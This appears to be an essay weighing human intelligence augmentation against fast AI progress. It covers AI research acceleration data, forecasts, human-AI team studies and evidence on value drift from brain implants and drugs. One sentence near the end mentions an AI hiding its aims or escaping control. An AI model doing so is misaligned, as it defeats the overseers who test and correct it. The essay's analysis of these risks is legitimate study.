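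A steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability has grown steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

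The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, so the two measures roughly agree. However, both have the weakness of relying heavily on tasks with clear right answers.

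### How much AI speeds up its own development

The gap between AI and people would widen even faster if AI took over improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so the increases may not be due to better models alone.

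Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to determine these percentages.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno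 a la IA* (2026). Most of the benefit came from people using AI as an assistant.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could have contributed.

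Naam's main objection is that AI does far worse in real research than on tests. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The tests suggest about 33 times as long at OpenAI, or nearly nine hours. Part of the gap exists because METR timed newcomers, and an expert might be up to ten times faster, but that still leaves a factor of three or more. His figures are a good reason to distrust claims that AI can already do a researcher's job, but they don't show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

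### How long it takes to improve a person

No treatment for healthy people has improved nearly this fast. An implant has to go through animal tests, a small trial for safety and a larger one for benefit. NeuroPace's implant, which detects and interrupts epileptic seizures, entered its first human trial in 2004, and American regulators approved it in 2013. Neuralink implanted its device in its first patient in January 2024, about eight years after the company was founded, and is still running trials.

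Drugs are no quicker to develop. The trade association BIO and its partners (2021) found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval in the United States. Only about 8% of the drugs that entered trials were approved. Those drugs were meant to treat illnesses, and regulators would probably demand stronger evidence of safety for a drug that healthy people took to think better.

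Governments can shorten the process in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their Covid vaccine in people in the spring of 2020, and Britain authorised it that December. But researchers in that trial could count infections within months, whereas harm to the brain might take years to appear.

AI developers can create new models without waiting for children to grow up or patients to recover from surgery. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Its developers could apply what they learned from each model to the next. They could also copy a successful model onto thousands of computers, whereas a successful implant still requires an operation for every person who wants it.

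### A child conceived in 2027

If a couple choose an embryo in mid-2027, their child will be born in early 2028 and turn 20 in 2048. The table compares the child's age with three forecasts.

| What the forecast says AI will be able to do | Date | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| Research so well that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | Not yet born |
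| Program so well that an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Mid-2028 | A few months |
| Outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 22 |

The first two forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular predictions. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2026). The group then concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress was even faster than it had thought. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

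They reached this date by several methods. Continuing the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that AI staff report gave mid-2028. But all the methods assume that a recent trend will continue, and the group's earlier model had treated the acceleration METR found as very unlikely. Even the member with the most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4% chance by November. They published quickly and warned of possible errors.

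Other people who follow AI closely are less sure. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says METR's report "is missing too much". Forecasting from time horizons is also a problem because, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

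These doubts make little difference in the child's case, because the child would still be at school even if the automated coder arrived 15 years later than Kokotajlo predicted in April.

The slowest forecast in the table leaves much more time for augmentation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of experts from April and May. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and their median date, if it happened at all, was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. If such an AI arrives much later than that, augmented people could have whole careers first. But the survey came before METR's report, and its demanding definition requires an AI to be better than nearly everyone at every desk job. An AI that was superhuman at AI research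 could change the world before it met that definition.

A child conceived in 2027 would also gain only a few IQ points from embryo selection. If strong genetic augmentation became possible in five to ten years, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, the first augmented children would turn 20 between about 2052 and 2057, after even the experts' median date.

### What a short delay would buy

Slower AI development would give augmentation more time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

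Delaying AI by a year or two might greatly help engineers who needed more time to test a system, but it would hardly help augmentation. An implant company could run one small safety trial in that time. The child conceived in 2027 would still be a toddler when a two-year delay ended, and would need a delay ten to twenty times as long.

A commenter on the 2023 forum post *We have to Upgrade* had studied neuroscience in order to enhance human intelligence, expecting AI to take 80 to 100 years. During their doctorate they found that universities put many obstacles in the way of research on enhancing healthy people. They came to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away, while their forecasts for AI kept getting shorter. They left to work on AI safety, and concluded that delaying AI would be easier than speeding up enhancement research.

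This is one person's judgement, but the reasoning is sound if the research needs decades. Extra money could pay for more laboratories, but children would still take as long to grow up. An agreement between governments could in principle delay AI for any length of time, but nobody has negotiated one yet.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares support augmentation but don't think it could ever let people keep up with unrestrained AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Engineers could in principle build a part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car, but they would have to understand horses extremely well, and they could build a fast car long before they reached that understanding. Even starting "two to twenty years" before the first mass-market car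 would not have been enough.

The analogy shows why a technology can be possible but still arrive too late. Car designers were free to use wheels and petrol, while anyone improving a horse had to keep the horse alive. AI engineers have a similar advantage over brain surgeons. Yudkowsky and Soares add that partial success could backfire, because if scientists half-understood how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before biologists could finish the work.

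The analogy between people and AI and horses and cars could fail in two ways. Engineers in 1908 had no doubt that engines could become more powerful, but AI might stall at some kinds of thinking for a long time, and then even slow improvements to people would matter. AI could also help to improve brains, whereas cars couldn't help to improve horses. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because AI would help most once it was already far ahead.

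The comparison with horses also treats augmented people and AI as rivals in a race, but people, unlike horses, have a say in whether the race takes place. In 1865, for example, the British Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads, and it kept that limit for 31 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that people have a say, since they want governments to halt AI.

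Perhaps the most important difference between people and horses is that people can use AI as a driver uses a car, without having to be as fast as it is. But they are useful only as long as the AI does better with them than without them.

### Whether a person still adds to the pair

Chess provides the longest record of people and computers working together. In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him, the former world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. People later called such partnerships centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Using three ordinary computers, they beat grandmasters who also had computers.

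Cramton and Stephen were much weaker players than the grandmasters. Their advantage was knowing when to trust each program and which positions to make it examine further. So the person who adds most to an AI may not be the one who is best at the task, which is a problem for plans that aim only at a high IQ.

The advantage didn't last, because chess programs have become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, almost every game now ends in a draw. But chess has fixed rules and clear results, so machines could master it sooner than most kinds of work.

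Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73% of the time, while together they managed 90%. In another, an AI detected fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they managed 69%. People who are worse at a task than the AI often can't tell which of its answers to reject.

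Pairs also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence for an advantage there is weak.

Later medical trials found the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

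Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in a described medical case. When the researchers gave the case directly to AI models, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Many left important details out of their questions or didn't act on a correct suggestion.

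These experiments used older models and mostly short tasks with a known answer, so they are poor evidence about research, where people still clearly contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The company's researchers say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

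The essay *Cyborg Periods* describes a sequence that fits both sets of results. In each field, people are better than AI at first, then people and AI do best together, and finally AI does better alone. Chess has reached the last stage, and AI research seems to be in the second.

Augmentation could lengthen the middle period, but perhaps not by much. Suppose AI would make a person unnecessary once it could handle tasks of a certain length, and an implant made that length four times as long. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would need two doublings to reach the new length, so the implant would keep the person useful for eight more months. That is close to the "few weeks or months" that Shulman expected. To stay useful for longer, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI.

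### What a slow step costs

A pair can also lose to an AI that works alone simply because the person is slow. Suppose a share h of a project has to pass through a person, and AI does the rest s times faster than a person would. If the whole project would take a person one unit of time, the human part takes h and the AI part takes (1 − h)/s. The speed-up is therefore:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

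Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 to show that adding processors does little to speed up a program with steps that must run one after another.

Suppose a project would take a person 100 days. If the person must still do 10% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the human part takes 10 days and the AI part takes 0.9. The project then takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast. If augmentation doubles the person's speed, the project takes 5.9 days, which is 16.9 times as fast as the original. AI working alone would finish in one day.

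| Share that passes through a person | Speed-up with an ordinary person | Speed-up with a person twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 67 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

Doubling a person's speed is valuable when they do much of the work. But a company that cut the human share of the work from 10% to 1% would raise its overall speedup from 9.2 to 50 times, far more than it would gain from augmentation. It could do this by changing its procedures, without surgery or a twenty-year wait. A company that cared only about speed would therefore spend its money on removing people from the process.

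Better AI doesn't help the pair much either. With a human share of 10%, the pair can become at most 10 times as fast, however fast the machine gets, or 20 times as fast if the person's speed doubles. So faster implants would do little to keep people level with AI unless they also made people think faster.

Making researchers faster may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because they may still have to wait for a training run or a colleague's decision. This may already be happening at Anthropic. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

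### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the person and the AI take turns, but the AI can work on one project while the person thinks about another. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Someone who supervises ten projects can get far more done, although each project still has to wait for them.

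It also leaves out unavoidable delays, such as waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Suppose such waiting takes up 5% of the original project, in addition to the 10% that passes through a person. The AI alone would then speed up the project by a factor of 16.8, and the augmented person with AI by a factor of 9.2. The AI's advantage would fall from about sixfold to less than twofold. People could therefore stay competitive for longer in medicine or construction than in software.

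Leaving out judgement is more serious, because finishing a project sooner doesn't help if the project was a bad idea. Imagine that an AI working alone completes 100 projects in the time that a pair completes 9, but that only 5% of the AI's projects are useful, compared with 90% of the pair's. The AI produces 5 useful results and the pair 8. These figures are invented, but METR's experience with the AI-designed tests shows that something like this can happen. This suggests that augmentation would help more by improving people's choice of projects than by making them faster. The pair would lose its advantage once the AI's choices became even moderately good. In this example, the AI would overtake the pair once 9% of its projects were useful.

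People also have authority, which doesn't depend on being quicker or better than a machine. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to release a system. A government could require human approval for such decisions, and if every competitor had to obey the same rule, none would fall behind the others by waiting for approval. The rule would be hard to keep if a rival country didn't adopt it.

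Approval also means little if the person can't follow what they are approving. As AI produces more work, someone who has to approve all of it must either delay the work or read less of each proposal. Augmentation could help if it let that person understand more of what they read, even if it didn't make them faster.

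## Whether a modified brain keeps its owner's values and identity

Making people better at directing AI could backfire if it also changed what they wanted. Nobody has made a healthy adult much more intelligent, so there is no direct evidence on how often this would happen. The closest evidence comes from patients whose treatment acts on parts of the brain involved in motivation.

### Personality after deep brain stimulation

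Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement but also connects to areas involved in mood and motivation. The treatment often works well, but some patients and families say the person has changed.

The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) describes a small French study from 2006. Two years after implant surgery, 65% of patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect was unchanged, and they were no more anxious or depressed than before. One patient said he felt like RoboCop. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, suspected that some couples had built their relationship around the illness. If so, a marriage could fail because the patient had recovered, even if the patient's character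 had not changed.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) found more reassuring results in a more careful study, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. Before surgery, they asked patients which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. The 49 patients who completed the study, and a partner or other carer for each, then rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before surgery and twice in the following year. On average, the ratings rose. After six months, 23 patients had gained substantially in at least one characteristic and 4 had lost substantially. That is a loss rate of 8%, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The ratings also covered only the characteristics patients had named, so they could have missed other changes, such as a new gambling habit.

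In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found much more change when they asked 17 patients and their close relatives to look back. Twelve patients thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. But the scoring made change easy to find, because one answer of "increased" among a trait's eight to ten questions counted as an increase in the whole trait if the other answers were "unchanged". Most of another 15 patients, who had a drug pump instead of electrodes, also reported changes, so the disease, its drugs or ageing may explain much of the pattern.

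In 2018 Gilbert and two colleagues argued that ethicists had created a "bubble" of speculation about personality change. They had reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few original studies to support it. Original studies are still scarce. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 papers, of which 65 were opinion pieces or reviews of other work, 10 were interview studies and only 2 had quantitative data.

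Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of the research on stimulation and personality. However, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could show whether stimulation directly causes personality changes. For example, switching a stimulator off for a week would reveal a direct effect on mood, but not a change that developed slowly from a new way of life.

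Some of the disagreement is only about how to define personality. *Becoming more oneself?*, a 2017 study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a definition that includes basic states such as movement. By that definition, curing a tremor changes someone's personality. Under a narrower definition, Gilbert is right that nobody can give a reliable rate of personality change, but there are enough consistent reports to take the risk seriously.

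### The woman who wanted to keep her implant

An implant can change someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. Rita Leggett, an Australian who had lived with epilepsy since birth, joined a trial of a seizure-warning device in 2010. Surgeons laid 16 electrodes on her brain, and a computer learned which patterns came before her seizures. A red light gave her about 15 minutes' warning, long enough for her medicine to work. Her seizures stopped. She felt like a new person, and told The New Yorker that she and the device "became one."

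In 2013 NeuroVista, the company that made the device, ran out of money and advised participants to have it removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy hers, according to an account quoted on jmason.ie (2024), but surgeons eventually took it out against her will. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed a patient from the trial over six years and described lasting trauma after the removal. They think the removal may have infringed the patient's rights.

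Hannah Galvin had the same device and hated it. It correctly warned her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she had never noticed, and she became depressed. She felt as if someone else were inside her head. So even with a full description of a device, we may not be able to predict how living with it will affect a particular person.

Leggett may have grieved because the device had become part of her mind, but her grief doesn't prove this. She had also lost her freedom from seizures, and someone who had to give back a good artificial leg would grieve too. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers the philosophical thesis that objects outside the brain can form part of a person's mental states. If that thesis is true, the law might protect an implant as it protects the mind.

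### Drugs that change what people want

Many Parkinson's patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the dopamine their brains lack. Dopamine is involved in reward as well as movement, and some of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse control disorder.

*Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found impulse control disorders in 14% of more than 3,000 Parkinson's patients. In a French study, 46% of patients taking dopamine agonists developed one within five years. Other estimates vary with how researchers ask and whom they count. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found them in 12.7% of patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's. *Risk factors for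 impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, a large study, found related behaviour in more than a quarter of patients at any one time.

Witt and colleagues say that dopamine agonists raise the risk of impulse control disorders by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a rate of 15.4% among patients taking the drugs and 6.9% among other patients. Doctors didn't assign the drugs at random in these studies, but many patients improve when they stop taking them, so the drugs are likely a cause.

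These cases are closer to value drift than a loss of cheerfulness is. After a change in a chemical signal, a careful man starts to want something that could ruin his family. He may be as intelligent as ever, and he may enjoy the new behaviour and see no reason to report it. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors ask someone else about it as well as the patient.

Stimulation can help indirectly by allowing patients to take less medicine, but it sometimes makes impulse problems worse. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports both recoveries and new addictions after surgery. In one 12-month comparison, impulse problems ended up about equally severe in patients who had surgery and those who didn't.

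### What patients can show about healthy people

The improvements that Merner and colleagues found probably wouldn't occur in healthy people, because treatment seems to have restored some of the characteristics that patients valued and Parkinson's had damaged.

The harms may carry over better to people without Parkinson's. Doctors have seen the same compulsive behaviour in people who take dopamine agonists for restless legs syndrome and have none of the brain damage of Parkinson's. This is a good reason to be wary of any augmentation that acts on reward or motivation, such as a device meant to make study more enjoyable. There is less reason to worry about an implant that only reads signals from the motor cortex, although Leggett's device also only read signals.

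These rates, such as the proportion of Parkinson's patients who gamble, can't be used to predict the effects of a much larger change. The patients had electrodes in one or two small areas, or took one kind of drug. Someone with twice as much cortex might have many unwanted changes or none.

### One cortex and three theories of identity

A modification might preserve someone's values without preserving the person. Philosophers distinguish being the same person from having the same character. For example, a generous man who becomes cruel is still the same man, which is why his friends can blame him.

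Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Anna's cortex every month with artificial tissue that does the same job. After eight years and four months, none of her original cortex remains. In another version, they leave her cortex alone and add 1% of its original size every month until she has twice as much. Whether Anna survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

The psychological-continuity account holds that a person remains the same person through a chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits. Derek Parfit gave a precise version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person today and a person tomorrow are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as almost everyone has from one day to the next. A later person is Anna if an unbroken chain of these strong connections leads back to her and never splits. If the artificial tissue preserves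 her memories and character, she easily survives the replacement on this account.

The extension is more troubling because Anna can survive slow change, on this account, and still lose almost everything she cared about. Suppose that learning to use the new cortex breaks 1% of her remaining links with her original self each month. Each day's change would pass Parfit's test, but only 37% of the links would remain after 100 months, and less than 1% after 500.

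On a bodily account, Anna is either a living human animal or the brain inside it. If she is the animal, she survives having her cortex replaced, just as she would survive a hip replacement, as long as the rest of her brain keeps her body alive. If she is her brain, she may not survive the replacement. Some philosophers would say that a brain can survive it, as a ship can survive having each plank replaced, but others would say that an electronic cortex isn't her brain. On either version, she survives the extension, because everything she started with is still there.

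On the no-self account, which has roots in Buddhism and the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, there is no lasting self to preserve, only thoughts and experiences that follow and cause one another. Hume compared the mind to a republic, which can change its members and its laws and still carry on. Someone who knows every detail of what happened to Anna's brain and experiences has nothing left to discover about whether she is still Anna. The surgery couldn't destroy her self, because she never had one, but it could still go badly, for example by making her miserable or destroying her love for her children.

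### Whether merging with AI could end the person

Susan Schneider's warning against merging with AI builds on this disagreement. In *Artificial You* (2019), she notes that supporters of merging tend to think of a person as a pattern of information that could run on a computer as well as in a brain. She makes three objections:

- A computer could run a copy of Anna's pattern while Anna was still alive. There would then be two individuals, and destroying the original wouldn't turn the copy into her.
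- Enhancement changes the pattern. If Anna is her pattern, then enough enhancement must end her, and nobody knows how much is enough.
- Nobody knows whether artificial parts can support conscious experience. A being that behaved like Anna might feel nothing.

Gradual replacement avoids the problem of copies, because there is never a second Anna. The other two objections remain, but they show only that people who pay to merge can't be sure of surviving, not that merging is fatal. The objection about enhancement may also wrongly count growing up as death. A woman of 40 has very few of the memories and wishes she had at 3, but nobody thinks the child died. The objection about consciousness is harder to answer, because a being that felt nothing might still insist that it was conscious.

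Parfit had already answered differently, suggesting that survival in the strict sense may not be what matters. He imagined a surgeon who transplants each half of a man's brain into a different body, and supposed that either half could carry all of the man's memories and character. If only one transplant worked, the man would survive. If both worked, there would be two people, and he couldn't be both, so by the strict test he would no longer exist. But the success of the second transplant can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection to someone in the future, whether or not that person is strictly the same one.

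This makes Schneider's doubts about strict identity less frightening, but it should not much reassure someone considering a very large change. If connection is what matters, losing most of it is nearly as bad as dying, however gradual the process. Parfit also thought connection comes in degrees. Anna would lose little of what matters if an implant left her with 95% of her memories and concerns, but almost all of it if a merger left her with 2%. Someone who wants to survive a merger and someone who wants to keep their values therefore both have to ask how much will remain.

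### How value drift differs by route

| Route | Where drift could come from | How easily others could notice and undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Genes that affect temperament as well as intelligence | Slowly, over a childhood, and no one could undo it |
| Implants | Stimulation near motivation circuits, or an AI that chooses what to send | Fairly easily, if family members are watching and the device can be switched off |
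| Emulation | Mistakes in modelling the parts of the brain behind drives and emotions | Easily with one copy and a saved original, but not once thousands of copies are at work |
| Radical redesign | Many linked changes at once, perhaps including changes to motivation | With difficulty, because there may be no earlier state to return to |

Embryo selection is unusual because it doesn't change an existing person's values, and the child develops her own as other children do. Benson-Tilsen suggests also choosing genes that would make her "exceptionally healthy and sane". That might prevent some bad outcomes, but somebody would have to decide what counts as sane, and a clinic that preferred obedient children could treat obedience as a sign of sanity.

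Benson-Tilsen's comparison of methods doesn't include radical redesign by an advanced AI. Unlike emulation, such a redesign would start with a working human brain, but it might keep little of the original. The risk of drift could therefore be as high as with emulation, or higher if the AI deliberately altered motivation.

A person's values can change through learning as well as drift. If Anna became much more intelligent and gave up eating meat because she now understood an argument she could never follow before, many people would call that learning. They would call it damage if she stopped caring about animals because an electrode had moved. In practice it may be hard to tell the two apart, since she could give fluent reasons in either case. One useful check is whether her reasons persuade intelligent people with unmodified brains, but this will fail if the arguments are too difficult for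 them.

### Whether a modified human is a safer start than an AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people come "pre-aligned" has further support when the changes to the brain are small, because people have long experience of judging human character but no comparable experience of judging minds that engineers have trained.

Dopamine agonists give a substantial minority of patients new and harmful desires, even though the drugs don't make anyone much smarter or build new brain tissue. Human values may be robust to education and argument but quite fragile when someone changes the chemistry of reward. To augment intelligence safely, researchers would need to know which circuits to avoid, but intelligence may depend partly on those circuits, since curiosity and persistence are forms of motivation.

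Engineers can also save a version of an AI, run the same test on it a thousand times, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the results. No ethics committee would allow much of this with a person. These advantages help with weaker systems, but they help little if the AI is hiding its aims or has already escaped control.

Starting from a human brain is therefore safer roughly in proportion to how much of the person remains after the modification. Nearly everything remains if a few more favourable genes add 10 IQ points. But if an AI has rebuilt an adult's brain from the brainstem up, the fact that the person started out human may offer little reassurance. Even a modification that perfectly preserves someone's values also preserves their bad ones.

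### Steps, tests and outside judges

The obvious safeguard is to change a little at a time and check the results before going on. Small steps make it easier to work out which change caused a problem, and they may also be easier to live with. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper about the stories people use to make sense of their lives, focuses on brain treatments that cause fast, far-reaching changes, including changes the patient wanted.

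But a large change can go unnoticed if it happens in small steps. Suppose each step shifts someone's values by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and observers can't notice a shift of less than 5. If they only compare the person with how they were before the latest step, they will miss even a 40-point shift over 20 steps, whereas they would notice the change at the third step if they compared the person with the original. Researchers should therefore record people's choices, spending and treatment of others before the first modification, and compare them with that record after every step.

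Tests need to cover what people do as well as what they say. Even for a well-known problem such as compulsive gambling, the German version of the standard questionnaire detects only 68% to 91% of cases, according to Witt and colleagues. A test for kinds of drift nobody has seen before would probably miss more.

Relatives and doctors can notice some changes that tests and patients miss. *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* reports that patients, carers and clinicians gave similar ratings of the patient's personality before surgery. Afterwards, carers and clinicians saw a decline, while the patients' ratings of themselves hardly changed. Families rated the patients' apathy and lack of restraint as worse than the patients did. Relatives aren't neutral, since a husband may dislike his wife's new independence, but their judgment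 doesn't depend on the altered brain.

Families and other outside judges would struggle to tell whether an augmented person's values had changed if that person had become far more intelligent than they were. Other augmented people could follow the person's reasoning, but their own values might have drifted in the same direction. A programme could reduce this problem by modifying people in stages and by different methods, so that at every stage some able people had not yet had the latest change.

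Being able to reverse a change to the brain is valuable, but the reversal is often incomplete. In one study cited by Witt and colleagues, every patient who stopped taking dopamine agonists recovered from their impulse control disorder. In another, up to half still had symptoms a year after stopping, and 30% did after two years. Reversal can also do harm, as it did to Leggett. *Consent in flux* (2026) proposes that researchers find out whether an implant's user depends on it or regards it as part of themselves and, if so, compare the medical risk of leaving it in with the harm of taking it out.

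Yudkowsky warned that the altered person may also refuse to go back, whatever they agreed beforehand. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estate to the peasants but fears he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he begs her. Anna could make a similar arrangement with her family. But enforcing it would mean forcing brain surgery on a woman who says she is happy as she is, which is very different from holding a man to a promise about land.

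Giving outside judges a veto over the next modification would be easier than giving them the power to reverse the last one, because nobody would have to operate on an unwilling person. If someone's values had begun to drift, a veto would at least keep them from gaining more ability to act on those values. The judges would need to use it early, while they could still understand the person and enforce their decision.
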